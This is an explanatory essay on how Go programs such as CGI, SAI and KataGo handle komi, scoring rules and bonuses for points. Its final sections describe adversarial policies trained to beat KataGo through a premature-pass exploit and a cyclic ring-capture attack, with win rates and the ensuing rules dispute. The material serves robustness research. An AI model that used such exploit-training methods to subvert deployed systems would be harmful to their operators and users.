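Labelling one game for many values of komi assumes that the players would have made the same moves at each value. In Morawiecki's thread, one poster asked why developers could not rescore their existing self-play games, since the policy network did not take komi into account. Pascutto replied by asking whether a player half a point behind wouldn't play differently from one half a point ahead. He also doubted that a policy network playing without search would know exactly when to pass under Japanese rules.

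Suppose Black leads by 3 points before komi, late in a game where komi is 7.5. Black is therefore losing and takes a risk, which fails. If a developer rescores the game at komi 0.5, the game becomes evidence that a 3-point lead is unsafe, although a player who knew komi was 0.5 would have played safely and won. CGI's policy network had no komi input, so it could not adapt to the komi, but it first learned from human players who knew the komi and took risks accordingly.

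The release notes for version 1.3 of KataGo illustrate how large this effect can be, using example numbers rather than measurements. If Black gets an extra free stone, giving White about 14 points would make the game fair again. Older KataGo networks might predict that Black would finish about 20 points ahead, because the losing side gave up about 6 more points on average by taking risks. The developers later trained the network to estimate the fair number of points directly.

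Morandin, Amato, Pascutto and colleagues (2018), in *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, avoid rescoring by playing new games. Their training system could return to a position in a finished game where one side was ahead, change komi by the size of the lead and play on from there. This made the game even and gave both sides a reason to play for the new komi.

SAI also needs far fewer outputs. Its network gives two numbers, α and β, and the chance that the player to move will win is

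1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + k))),

where k is the komi, counted as positive if White is to move and negative if Black is. The number α is the expected lead on the board for the player to move, and β measures how settled the game is. Suppose that Black is to move and α is 7. Early in the game β might be 0.1, and Black's chances are 51% at komi 6.5 and 49% at 7.5. When the game is practically over and β is 10, they are 99.3% and 0.7%.

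The formula gives a chance of winning for every komi, including values outside CGI's range. However, its curve is smooth, while the real chances under area scoring change in steps of two points. Morandin and colleagues note that komi of 7.5 and 8.5 are equivalent on their 7×7 board, but the formula always gives them different chances. The researchers report very strong play, but only on that small board, where most training runs took less than a week on three personal computers.

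In these first experiments they deliberately did not give the network komi as an input. Each game has one komi and one result, and many pairs of α and β give the same chance of winning at a single komi. A network given the komi could therefore output a pair that was right for that value and wrong for all the others.

### The rules as an input

David Ongaro had proposed a komi input in Morawiecki's thread, and another poster, Detlef Schmicker, replied that the program Oakfoam already had one. This input grouped komi values into three classes, with 5.5 and 6.5 in the same class because they differ so little under Chinese scoring. Schmicker had not really tested whether it helped. Pascutto thought a separate network for each komi would be stronger if there were enough games to train them all.

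KataGo solved the data problem by generating games under many rules from the start. David Wu lists ten numbers that its network receives besides the board. Five record which of the last five moves were passes, one is komi divided by 15, from the perspective of the player to move, two identify the ko rule, and one indicates whether suicide is legal. The last combines komi with the size of the board to indicate whether they are odd or even, so the network doesn't have to discover the two-point steps itself.

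The network's first layer computes a set of features for each point on the board. The ten numbers raise or lower each feature by the same amount at every point, so all later calculations can depend on the rules. Training encourages the network to use these numbers. If Black leads by 7 at the end of two similar games, one at komi 6.5 and one at 7.5, the first is labelled a win for Black and the second a loss. A network that ignored komi would give Black the same chance of winning in both positions and would be penalized for at least one of them.

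In the main run of 2019, the program chose the rules at random before each game. It allowed suicide in half the games and picked at random between two versions of the ko rule. It drew komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, rounded to the nearest half point. In 5% of games it used a standard deviation of 10 instead, so that it also trained on unusual komi.

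These settings gave the network much more practice with some komi values than others. About 700,000 of the 4.2 million games, or one in six, had a komi of 6.5, but only about 3,400 had a komi of 0.5. The program cut off both distributions at three standard deviations, so this method never produced a komi below −23 or above 37, though the program also adjusted komi in some games to make them fair.

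David Wu thinks the random rules had little effect on KataGo's overall strength. He introduced them mainly to make it more useful for analysing amateur games. His tests don't show how well it plays at each komi. A new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one before replacing it, and these games always used a komi of 7.5. The matches against other programs also used 7.5.

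KataGo's komi input also affects its policy output, so the policy can favor riskier moves when the player to move is losing because of the komi. This is an advantage over CGI's design, where the 41 outputs adjust the evaluation of a position for komi but the policy network favors the same moves regardless.

Outside Go, researchers call this approach goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. An ordinary value network estimates V(s), the expected result from a state s under one fixed objective. A goal-conditioned network estimates V(s, g), where g describes the goal, and the policy also depends on both s and g. For a robot arm, g might be the point the hand should reach. The training system picks a goal for each attempt and rewards the arm for reaching it. In KataGo, g is the set of rules in force, and some of these rules also change which moves are legal.

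Goal-conditioned training often reuses failed attempts. If the arm misses its target but touches another point, the developers can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching that point. CGI's labels apply the same idea to komi. The difficulty Pascutto raised arises when the labels record what players achieved while pursuing a different goal, because players pursuing the new goal might have done better.

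Random goals also help to separate "win at komi 7.5" from "win under the rules in force", which self-play at a single komi cannot do. When komi varies, a network that always evaluates for 7.5 makes errors that training can correct. At best, KataGo learns to win under the rules in its input, so if an operator enters the wrong komi, it will play for that komi.

### Adding Japanese rules

The 2019 run used only area scoring. By late November 2019, players were discussing a draft of territory rules in the forum thread *KataGo planned rules* (2019). The first full version of the rules was stable enough for a complete training run, according to the KataGo project. That run lasted from December 2019 to June 2020, and KataGo's training history lists support for Japanese rules among the run's new features.

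The developers needed exact rules because a self-play program has to score its own games. A poster in *The most convenient computer territory scoring rules* points out that a network trained only on human games might not need exact rules, because the records already contain the correct final scores.

In KataGo's training games under territory scoring, the players settle disputes about dead stones by playing through the two extra phases mentioned in the first section, called cleanup phases. In the second phase, every move earns a point. Suppose White has walled off 20 points, not counting the one occupied by a dead black stone, and needs four moves to capture the stone while Black passes. White fills four points and earns four back, so the score is the same as if the players had agreed to remove the stone. If White can't capture the stone, it stays on the board and counts as alive.

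The first phase changes only the ko rules, so that a ko threat in one part of the board cannot save a dead group in another. KataGo starts the compensation later because the new ko rules sometimes force a player to add a protective move. If that move also earned a point, both players would compete to move first in the cleanup, which doesn't happen under real Japanese rules.

According to the version 1.3 notes, the first networks from this run might leave some neutral points unfilled, since KataGo's rules did not strictly require players to fill them before passing. The networks might also still mishandle some seki and double-ko positions. If such positions are rare, a network gets little practice in using the scoring input where it matters.

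The network's design may have contributed to errors of this kind in earlier runs. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature according to its average behaviour in training. If a feature is active only in rare positions, the rescaling can be wrong in those positions. In their notes on methods, KataGo's developers say they suspect this caused some confusion between Japanese and Chinese rules in rare sekis. The problem improved in runs without batch normalisation, but the developers did not test the explanation carefully.

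### Rules that never came up in training

Scoring code can apply any rule that a programmer can write down, but the network's estimates may no longer be good enough to guide the search. KataGo's rules page gives examples where they would be and where they would not. Many Chinese tournaments ban a particular repeating sequence in which one player keeps giving up two stones to take back one. The developers expect that a network trained without the ban would work unchanged in a program that enforced it, because the sequence is rare and the search would leave out the illegal move.

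They give the opposite warning about a correction to the territory rules at the start of 2021. The old rules gave a different result from Japanese practice in a basic position with two kos. Users who install the new program with an old network may still get wrong evaluations there, so they have to update both.

A network with several outputs has no output for a rule outside its range. CGI, for example, cannot use its value network directly at komi 40, but the operator at least knows that the network does not cover this case. The 41 outputs also do not distinguish area from territory scoring, because two games with the same area lead can have different territory leads.

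A network with a rule input gives an estimate for any number the operator enters, whether or not training covered anything like it. For KataGo, the best-documented case is board size. The main run of 2020 used boards from 7×7 to 19×19, but according to the notes on methods, KataGo appears to play at a high level on boards with sides in the 20s and 30s without further training. Much of what the network learned still applies because its basic operations work the same way at every point and local fights follow the same rules on a larger board.

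The developers describe this as an impression and give no match results. A special release for boards up to 29×29 comes with a warning that KataGo's networks "might behave poorly in some cases" above 19×19. Even if the impression is right, success on larger boards does not imply success with a new scoring method. A larger board extends the range of sizes the network has trained on, but the network might have no input that represents the new scoring method.

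The meaning of a network's input can be arbitrary. KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network trained for a variant of Go in which White tries to make a living group anywhere on the board, with komi near 360. The trainers used a modified program that encodes komi differently. To use the network in the ordinary program, an operator has to enter a komi of 20, because this produces the same input that stood for about 360 in training. The network then evaluates positions for the intended variant, but the scoring code uses 20 as the actual komi and miscounts lines of play that involve passes.

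## Winning and winning by more points

Even a program with the right rules may play in ways its users dislike, because most strong Go programs train only on who won. A win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by 50.

Suppose a program is well ahead near the end of a game and has two possible moves. One wins by about 1 point and the other by about 20, and the chance of winning is 99% after either. The training objective gives no reason to prefer the larger win, so small errors in the network's estimates decide the choice. If the network estimates 99.1% for the first move and 98.9% for the second, the program plays the first and wins by about 19 fewer points.

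Giving up points can also be good play. A player who is 20 points ahead may give up 5 of them to protect a group that the opponent could still attack. David Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games prefer simple moves when winning and complicated ones when losing. A spectator can't easily tell a careful move from one that loses points for no benefit.

When a program is far behind, ignoring the margin can make it lose games it could have won. If every move has an estimated 1% chance of winning, errors in the estimates again determine which move it chooses, but here the points matter because an opponent who makes small mistakes is much more likely to lose a 10-point lead than a 30-point lead. The program's estimates mostly don't reflect this, because they come from self-play between equally strong players. In a note in the *ICGA Journal*, Althöfer endorses the diagnosis that search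 programs choose poor moves in very one-sided positions because of a "low signal-to-noise ratio".

Programs sometimes choose the move that wins by the most points even when any move would win. In their 2018 work on 7×7 boards, Morandin and colleagues gave 13 strong SAI networks five positions, each with at least two winning moves. In one position, White would win with any move, even a pass, but only one move won by the most points. The networks chose that move more than 90% of the time, even with SAI's score-seeking setting (described below) switched off. They were less reliable in three of the other positions. In two of these, the policy output favoured a familiar shape that lost a point.

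### What players and students want instead

Whether any of this is a fault depends on the user. A club that enters a program in a tournament wants it to win, and a half-point win is enough. A student who copies the program's endgame moves may learn to lose points. *SAI* (Morandin, Amato et al., 2019), which extends the program to 9×9 boards, gives further reasons to want a program that plays for points. Such a program could rate players by the number of bonus points they need to win half their games, and players could improve by gradually reducing that number. The paper also mentions AlphaGo's weak endgame moves, which are easiest to find in the published games that did not end in resignation.

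During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, many commentators judged positions by visible territory and thought the early games were close. The AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that AlphaGo "doesn't care how many points it wins by". He called this an unforeseen maximum, meaning that the best way to achieve an objective is one people did not expect. Human players build a lead when they try to win, so people expected a strong program to do the same. But they were using the lead as a proxy for winning, and AlphaGo's objective did not include it.

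After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky warned that the close-looking games might be a quirk of the search method, and that some of the odd moves were simply bad. A narrow win therefore does not show that the program was in control throughout.

### Playing better with a false komi

Dynamic komi is an older remedy that developers first used in programs with rollouts. Before a move, the program replaces the real komi with a false one that makes the game look roughly even. It then searches for the best move at that komi, where good and bad moves have clearly different chances of winning.

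CGI, with its 41 komi outputs, can read off a suitable value directly. Wu and colleagues average each output with the rollouts' estimate and look for the komi closest to the real one at which Black's chances are between 45% and 55%. Suppose that the real komi is 7.5 and Black's chances are 57% at komi 10.5 and 53% at 11.5. The target is then 11.5, a change of 4 points. The program multiplies this change by

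1 / (1 + e^(8(i/361 − 0.45))),

where i is the number of the move. The factor is 0.97 at the start, one half at move 162 and below 0.05 by move 300. In this example the program would use a komi of 9.5 at move 162 and almost the real komi in the last moves. This fading is important, because a program playing White that still used 11.5 at the end would be satisfied with letting Black lead by 11, which loses at 7.5. DeepZenGo's komi error never faded, so it was most harmful where dynamic komi has almost disappeared.

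Wu and colleagues tested the method in handicap games, with CGI playing White against an earlier version of itself at a komi of 0.5. With a one-stone handicap, Black moves first, and with larger handicaps Black starts with two to four stones on the board. A stone is worth about 7 points, and the researchers stopped at four stones because the network's outputs end at a komi of 27.5. The table gives CGI's win rates with the real komi, the new method, and an older method that shifts komi according to the average rollout score.

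| Handicap stones | Real komi | New dynamic komi | Older method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 41.6% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 18.4% | 22.0% |

Each figure comes from 250 games and has a margin of error of about 4 to 6 percentage points. The improvements from the new method at one and two stones could be due to chance, but those at three and four are less likely to be. Across all four handicaps, CGI won 493 of 1,000 games with the new method and 413 with the real komi, which is strong evidence that the false komi helped. The results do not show which of the two dynamic methods is better. CGI won 83.2% of even games with the new method and 80.8% with the real komi, a difference well within the margin of error.

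CGI therefore won more games by playing for an objective that its developers knew was wrong. Its network could already tell good moves from bad ones, but only at a komi where the result was still in doubt.

The false komi has to change quickly enough to help. A third method, which moved komi by one point at a time, won 71.6%, 46.8%, 30.4% and 9.2% of the handicap games, no better than using the real komi. The benefit may also depend on having many komi outputs. With an ordinary value network, dynamic komi can affect only the rollouts, and the new method won 73.2%, 53.2%, 30.8% and 10.4%, about the same as the 41-output program without dynamic komi. The paper does not report how the ordinary network did at the real komi, so part of the shortfall may come from a weaker network.

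### SAI's curve

A developer could instead drop the win-or-loss reward and train the program to maximise its margin. Morandin and colleagues argued against this in 2018 because the search averages results over many positions. Suppose one move wins by 0.5 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 0.5, for an average of +0.4. Another wins by 60.5 points 10% of the time and otherwise loses by 5.5, for an average of +1.1. A program that maximises the average margin chooses the second move and usually loses.

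SAI keeps the chance of winning as its basic quantity but calculates it for any number of bonus points. If x is the number of imaginary points that the code gives to the player to move, the formula from the previous section becomes

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + k + x))).

As before, α is the expected lead, β measures how settled the game is, and k is the komi. With x = −10, the formula gives the chance of winning by more than 10 points.

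The formula also shows why programs waste points when they have a big lead. If p is the chance of winning, one more point raises it by roughly β × p × (1 − p). At p = 50% this is 0.25β, but at 99% it is only about 0.01β, so a point has about 1/25 as much effect. Morandin and colleagues compare this to the vanishing gradient problem, in which a network stops learning because its error signal is too small.

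SAI gets around this by evaluating moves with a handicap. A setting called λ controls its size. At λ = 0 there is no handicap, at λ = 1 the handicap brings the estimated chance of winning to 50%, and at λ = 0.5 it brings the chance halfway there. A second setting, μ, defines the other end of a range of handicaps in the same way, and SAI averages the chance of winning over that range. If μ equals λ, SAI uses that single handicap.

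Suppose that a player is 12 points ahead after komi and β is 0.6. One move keeps the lead at 12 and another reduces it to 8. If β stays the same, the formula gives these values:

| Setting | Lead stays at 12 | Lead drops to 8 | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 0.7 |
| λ = 0.5, μ = 0 | 95.3% | 74.8% | 20.4 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 50.0% | 8.3% | 41.7 |

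The search calculates the range at an earlier position and uses it for the positions that follow. If it recalculated the range after each move, a player who blundered from a winning position into a losing one would get imaginary bonus points, which would partly hide the mistake.

The 9×9 experiments in *SAI* (2019) measured how much this reduces the win rate. Three strong networks played 400 games in each setting against themselves and against three weaker networks. When they played White against the weakest opponent, their average winning margin rose from 7.5 to 31.2 points at λ = μ = 1, and they lost hardly any extra games. Against themselves and the strongest of the weaker networks, their win rate fell quickly as λ rose. The researchers had expected this because a program that is ahead takes risks to gain points it doesn't need, and one that is behind gets what the paper calls a "delusional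 overestimate" of its chances.

Dynamic komi also makes a losing position look better than it is, and it helped CGI in handicap games. The strength of the opponents may explain the difference. CGI was playing a program that it beat in about 80% of even games, so if CGI stayed close, its opponent was likely to make mistakes that an equal opponent would make less often. CGI's false komi also shrank towards the end of the game, whereas SAI at λ = 1 always uses the full handicap.

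The researchers also saw that high settings of λ in training weakened the program. They did not fully understand why, and they mostly kept λ at 0 or 0.1 during self-play.

SAI can also give opponents a handicap in points. Its estimate of the fair komi on this board is 7. In a match with Oh Chimin, a professional-level player, it won as White at komi 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5 and lost at 1.5. It then won as Black by 1.5 points, although White received a komi of 13.5.

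### KataGo's bonus for points

KataGo adds a second objective instead of shifting komi. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and the search adds a score bonus of

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b).

Here x is the final margin after komi, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board and c is the weight of the bonus. David Wu added the bonus to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing handicap games.

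The arctangent is steep near zero and flattens out farther away. With c at 0.4, its value for most of the main run, finishing 1 point above the predicted margin on a full-sized board adds 0.013, finishing 10 above adds 0.12 and finishing 100 above adds 0.35. The bonus always stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so a small chance of an enormous win adds little, which prevents the problem with average margins. A certain win also always beats a certain loss, because the worst win is worth more than 0.6 and the best loss less than −0.6.

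The search resets x₀ before each move, so the steep part of the curve stays at the expected result. If x₀ stayed at zero, an extra point would be worth about one-eleventh as much to a player 60 points ahead as to one in an even game. KataGo plays its training games to the end without resigning, and the bonus also makes decided games more useful for training, because good moves can still increase the bonus.

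The bonus can lead KataGo to give up some chance of winning for more points, which is a drawback for a user who only wants to win. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the total that KataGo tries to maximize, so a safe extra point near the predicted margin is worth about 0.7 percentage points of winning chance. In the example of wins by 1 and 20 points, if the network had predicted a win by 10, the larger win would earn an extra 0.24, equal to 12 percentage points of winning chance. Extra points count for less when the score is uncertain, because the search averages the bonus over a range of likely scores. David Wu's comparison runs did not test the bonus separately, so they don't show whether it makes KataGo lose games it would otherwise win.

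### Does a bonus for points protect against a wrong komi?

A program that also plays for points has a reason to keep trying after it has met the wrong target. This could matter in games like those in Althöfer's informal experiments, where both sides often won by their own rules. In the thread that Morawiecki started, Althöfer linked these shared wins to the programs' tendency to win narrowly, and suggested that it might help find compromises in real conflicts where both sides can gain. If both programs in his Go example also played for points, Black would keep trying to increase its lead and White to reduce it, even when the lead already let both win by their own rules.

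When only one komi is real, the extra effort to gain points can make up for a wrong komi setting. A wrong komi changes every final margin by the same amount, so it does not affect which of two finished boards is better for Black. Suppose the real komi is 6.5, and a program using KataGo's bonus plays Black with komi set to 7.5. It can finish with a lead of 7 or 5 points before komi. It counts both as losses, but the bonus favours 7, which wins the game. If the program plays White and can hold Black to either lead, it counts both as wins, and the bonus favours 5, the only one that wins for White under the real komi.

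The bonus has much less effect when the wrong komi favors a gamble. Suppose that Black can either be sure of keeping a lead of 7 points or try a move that has a 30% chance of raising the lead to 9 and otherwise cuts it to 5. Keeping the lead guarantees a win at komi 6.5 but a loss at 7.5, so at 7.5 the gamble looks better by 0.6. The gamble lowers Black's average lead by 0.8 points, but this reduces the bonus by only about 0.01, so the program gambles. At this weight, the bonus prevents only gambles with less than about a 1.3% chance of success.

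A larger weight would prevent more of them, but it would have to be about 56 times as large to stop the 30% gamble. A single point would then be worth as much as 37 percentage points of winning chance, and a program with the correct komi would lose winnable games by trying to increase its margin. The score would become a new proxy, worse than winning at komi 7.5, which gives the wrong winner in less than 1% of games at 6.5. SAI's lower win rate against equal opponents shows that pursuing a larger margin loses games even at moderate handicaps.

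The bonus also offers little protection if the scoring method itself is wrong, because the margin comes from the same count as the result. For example, a program that maximises its area score has no reason to avoid needless moves inside its own territory, which lose points under Japanese rules. If the count treats dead stones as alive, both the winner and the margin can be wrong. In the first section's example, a single dead stone left on the board changed the score by 21 points, and a program that maximises the mechanical score would play extra moves to capture it even if human players would already have agreed to remove it. The next section covers a related dispute over whether KataGo takes points into account when it passes.

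## The passing attack on KataGo and the dispute over its rules

KataGo receives the rules as an input and trained on many versions of them, so it should avoid the mismatch that affected DeepZenGo, but it can still lose because of how a game is scored. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose is to beat KataGo. When KataGo's strongest network at the time played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. Go players objected that KataGo had won those games under any rules people use, and a long argument followed about which rules KataGo was playing by.

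### How a weak player wins

The adversary walls off one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, leaving weak stones scattered there. Any strong player would call these stones dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes, and the game ends. The scoring routine removes dead stones only from pass-alive territory, and KataGo's area is not pass-alive, so the weak stones count as alive.

In an invented example, the adversary plays Black and has placed 60 stones, 25 of them around a corner with 30 empty points and 35 scattered through White's area. KataGo has placed 59 white stones, and neither player has captured any. The other 212 empty points each connect to both black and white stones, so they count for neither player. Black scores 60 + 30 = 90. White scores 59 plus a komi of 6.5, or 65.5, and loses by 24.5 points. If the players had first removed the 35 dead black stones, White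 would have won by 257.5.

Both sides have placed nearly the same number of stones, so the stones almost cancel out in the score, and the adversary only needs a corner worth more than komi to win.

The adversary's network started with random weights and trained only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. Wang and colleagues could run positions through KataGo's network but did not use its internal weights. At KataGo's turns, the adversary's search sampled a move from KataGo's own policy output, so it learned what KataGo would do rather than what a good player would do. The researchers began with a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training and moved on to stronger versions as the adversary improved. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo's network.

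The resulting adversary is a very bad Go player. According to the team's page *Human games*, Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beat it by 314.5 points in one game and 253.5 in another. KataGo's network without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player and would beat an amateur like Wang, yet it loses to the adversary.

### A few moves of search

The passing attack nearly stops working when KataGo searches. To find the danger, the search has to try KataGo's pass and then the opponent's, after which the scoring routine runs and returns a loss. With 8 visits per move, the search often did not reach that second pass. The adversary won 88% of those games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% when it assumed KataGo moved without searching. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes 8 visits as about the limit of what this adversary can exploit.

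The first version of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), claimed a win rate above 50% against KataGo with "near-superhuman" search, which is hard to reconcile with the later limit. KataGo's author, David Wu, posting on Reddit as icosaplex, objected to applying that label to a search of 64 visits per move. He wrote that this might be near-superhuman in ordinary positions, but that there was no reason to expect it in positions so unlike those in training.

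Adam Gleave, one of the paper's authors, agreed in the thread that the attack's win rate fell to 10% above 100 visits. Another user calculated that an ordinary graphics card could complete 100 visits in half a second. Wu added that programs use millions of visits per move in serious matches. Some users concluded that the researchers had removed a safety feature before reporting that the system was unsafe.

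That is a fair criticism of any claim that KataGo loses this way when run normally. Gleave replied that some bots on the KGS server play without search and still beat strong players. The result is more interesting as evidence about the network, which lost even though its input included the right rules.

### Which rules was KataGo playing?

Most of the early objections on Reddit were about scoring. The user ThatSpysASpy wrote that players remove dead stones before counting, so the territory was KataGo's. This user assumed that KataGo had trained under ordinary human rules. A 6-dan player called the work "completely worthless research". In a thread on the forum LessWrong with the same title as the 2022 paper, ChristianKl argued that KataGo basically plays by human rules and would win under them.

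The critics were right about human rules but wrong about KataGo's training. The winner of the invented game above depends on the rules as follows:

| Rules | What happens to the dead stones after two passes | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese or Japanese rules between people | The players agree to remove them | White (KataGo) |
| Plain Tromp-Taylor | They stay and count as alive | Black |
| KataGo's area rules in training | The scoring routine removes only those in pass-alive territory | Black |
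| KataGo's territory rules in training | Play continues, and White can capture them at no cost | White, after capturing them |

Wang and colleagues used KataGo's own area rules from training, which they call modified Tromp-Taylor, and set KataGo to play by them.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later joined the research team, made a more careful objection on Reddit. He thought that the adversary left its stones in pass-alive territory, where KataGo had not needed to capture them in training, and that the researchers then scored the games as if KataGo should have captured them.

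Gleave replied that the adversary was a modified copy of KataGo with the scoring code unchanged. He also explained that White's territory in the published games was not pass-alive, meaning that if White passed forever, Black could surround and capture the white stones. KataGo would therefore have lost these games under either version of Tromp-Taylor.

Pelrine then noticed that Black's corner was not pass-alive either, and asked whether White should therefore win by komi. Gleave answered that the corner counted for Black because it contained no white stones. Even one dead white stone there would have cancelled it. In the invented game, if White had placed a 60th stone in the corner and both players had then passed, White would have won by 66.5 to 60. (A sensible opponent would capture the stone first.)

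This persuaded Pelrine, who had seen positions in the games where two moves in a row were enough to capture something, so the territory was far from pass-alive. He concluded that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules going on". A Go player on LessWrong who had blamed the automatic scoring also withdrew the claim after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

Tony Wang wrote on LessWrong that the adversary did win on a technicality, but one "that KataGo was trained to be aware of". A follow-up reply in the thread added that KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and that every area rule KataGo has ever supported scores the published sample games as losses for KataGo. KataGo's published rules support this, since their area scoring has no step where players agree to remove stones.

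Some people also suspected that KataGo passed early because of optional features meant for games against humans. One makes it more likely to pass when the game seems to be over, and another proposes which stones are dead. Wang and colleagues switched these features off, and most of their games used a mode that does not support them.

The researchers overstated how much KataGo had trained with Tromp-Taylor rules. Gleave wrote in the Reddit thread that it had trained primarily with them, and quoted David Wu's original paper. That paper describes the 2019 run, but the network they attacked came from later training that also included territory scoring. Wu told the researchers that modified Tromp-Taylor made up "a few %" of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% if one ignores differences that don't matter here, such as the ko rule. It was still at least as common as any other combination of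 rules. All of KataGo's area rules treat uncaptured stones the same way, so these figures probably understate how often the network had seen the relevant scoring.

### Why self-play did not correct the mistake

If KataGo trained under these rules, self-play should have punished early passes. Gleave thought that the interesting question was why it had not.

One reason is that self-play rarely produces such positions. The Reddit user Background-Try3987 argued that the losing side in a training game keeps playing until it has nowhere left to play, so the winner has captured most of the dead stones by the time both sides pass. The user also claimed that 90% of training games end on an estimate of the winner, and that KataGo cannot tell when it is playing under Tromp-Taylor rules. Both claims conflict with Wu's account, in which training games run to the end and the network receives the rules.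 The argument about the losing side does not depend on either claim.

Another Reddit user, ummicantthinkof1, explained how search could hide the weakness during training. KataGo's training games use search, which Wu put at about 1,500 visits for the moves recorded as training examples. If one side considers scattering stones in the other's territory and relying on an early pass, its search finds the opponent's refutation, and it chooses another move. The refutation never appears in the game, so the policy output, which learns from the positions that do appear, is not trained to find it.

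This also limits the LessWrong reply's argument that the network learns whatever its search finds because it learns to imitate that search. The network only learns this way from positions that come up in training. A LessWrong poster who accepted the facts about the scoring made a similar distinction, saying that training could in principle have taught the network about the exception but may have offered too few examples.

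The network may also have seen many examples in which passing was harmless. When all the enemy stones in a player's area are dead, passing does no harm under area rules if the territory is pass-alive, because the scoring routine removes the stones. It also does no harm under territory rules, because the cleanup phases give the player time to capture them. Passing loses the game only if area rules apply, the territory is safe in practice but not pass-alive, and the stones left on the board change the winner. Passing when the enemy stones are dead would therefore have been a good rule of thumb for most of training.

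This is a guess about what the network learned. A researcher could test it by switching the scoring input from area to territory in positions from the adversary's games and comparing the probability of passing in the policy output. If the probability hardly changed, the scoring rule would have little effect on the policy output in the positions where the rule matters most.

Wu gave an example from ordinary play to show that the problem is wider than passing. The flying dagger is a complicated opening pattern named after the professional Mi Yuting. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo (a superhuman program) and probably others misjudged many of its variations because they had explored too few of them in self-play. People who had studied these variations could exploit the mistakes. KataGo handles the pattern well only because its developers added variations chosen by people to its training. Wu concluded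 that self-play training produces superhuman play in positions like those it explores, which may not include all the important ones.

KataGo thus had the right rule in both its scoring routine and its network's input. A short search was enough for KataGo to apply the rule through the scoring routine. The input gave the network the information it needed, but training did not ensure that the network would use that information in positions that had rarely come up.

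### Was KataGo doing what its users want?

ChristianKl defended KataGo, arguing that its developers made it for people, who would find it annoying if it insisted on capturing stones that everyone knew were dead. On this view, KataGo passed as a person would want it to, even though it lost the game on a technicality, and the researchers should have congratulated its developers. Another poster in the thread liked this view and wrote that the network's failure to evaluate the positions as lost was "either a bug or a feature" depending on what one thinks KataGo is trying to do.

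This argument has some merit. If the intended objective is to win under human rules, passing was fine, and the network came closer to that objective than its training objective required. People usually worry about the opposite case, in which a system does well on its training objective but badly on the intended one.

However, KataGo's behaviour with search is a reason not to give it much credit. With more than a few visits it stops passing and captures the stones, so the whole program plays to win the mechanical count when its search can predict that count. A program that had learned to follow human conventions would have no reason to play differently with more search. KataGo's developers had written features to make it pass as people do, but these were switched off. The network's passes suited human players here, but the same lack of practice could just as easily have produced a habit no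 user would want.

ChristianKl also argued that KataGo does not play for a larger margin under area rules. He had watched it play a training game and thought it captured only enough stones to win comfortably. He suggested that if it gave the score more weight, it would capture every dead stone before passing, and the attack would fail. The other poster replied that KataGo does play for larger wins, but leaves stones on the board when it predicts that capturing them would gain no points.

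The second explanation fits the rules better. Capturing a dead stone in pass-alive territory gains nothing, so a program could maximise its score and still leave such stones alone. But in the adversary's games, the captures were worth an enormous number of points and decided who won, so a player who counted correctly would make them even without a bonus for points. KataGo's network did not count correctly. Gleave wrote that the network usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.9% even on the move when it passed.

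The points bonus could not have helped directly in these games either, because KataGo applies it during search, and the adversary's best results came against KataGo playing straight from its policy output, without search. The bonus could have affected play indirectly through training, but only in positions that the training games reached.

### An attack with no scoring dispute

Wang and colleagues next blocked the passing attack by changing KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own pass-alive territory. The original adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

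This rule is itself a proxy for "pass when playing on cannot help". It goes wrong in a seki, where the shared empty points are legal moves outside either player's pass-alive territory, so the modified KataGo may have to play on them and lose its own stones. The researchers describe the modified and unmodified versions as about equally strong, but the modified version won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. This suggests a small but real loss of strength, perhaps partly because of sekis.

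The researchers then trained a new adversary against the modified KataGo. Training took much longer, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo's network, and the adversary found a different weakness. In what the researchers call the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a group of stones, KataGo surrounds the group with a ring, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

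| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | modified | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | modified | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | original | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so the true figure for ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even at 58%, this attack would still win more than half its games, whereas a hundred visits are enough to mostly prevent the passing attack.

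Search helps less against the attack that captures a ring of stones, because the capture may be many moves away. Until the search reaches it, the program relies on a value network that evaluates the ring as safe. In the passing attack, the scoring routine corrects the network as soon as the search reaches two consecutive passes.

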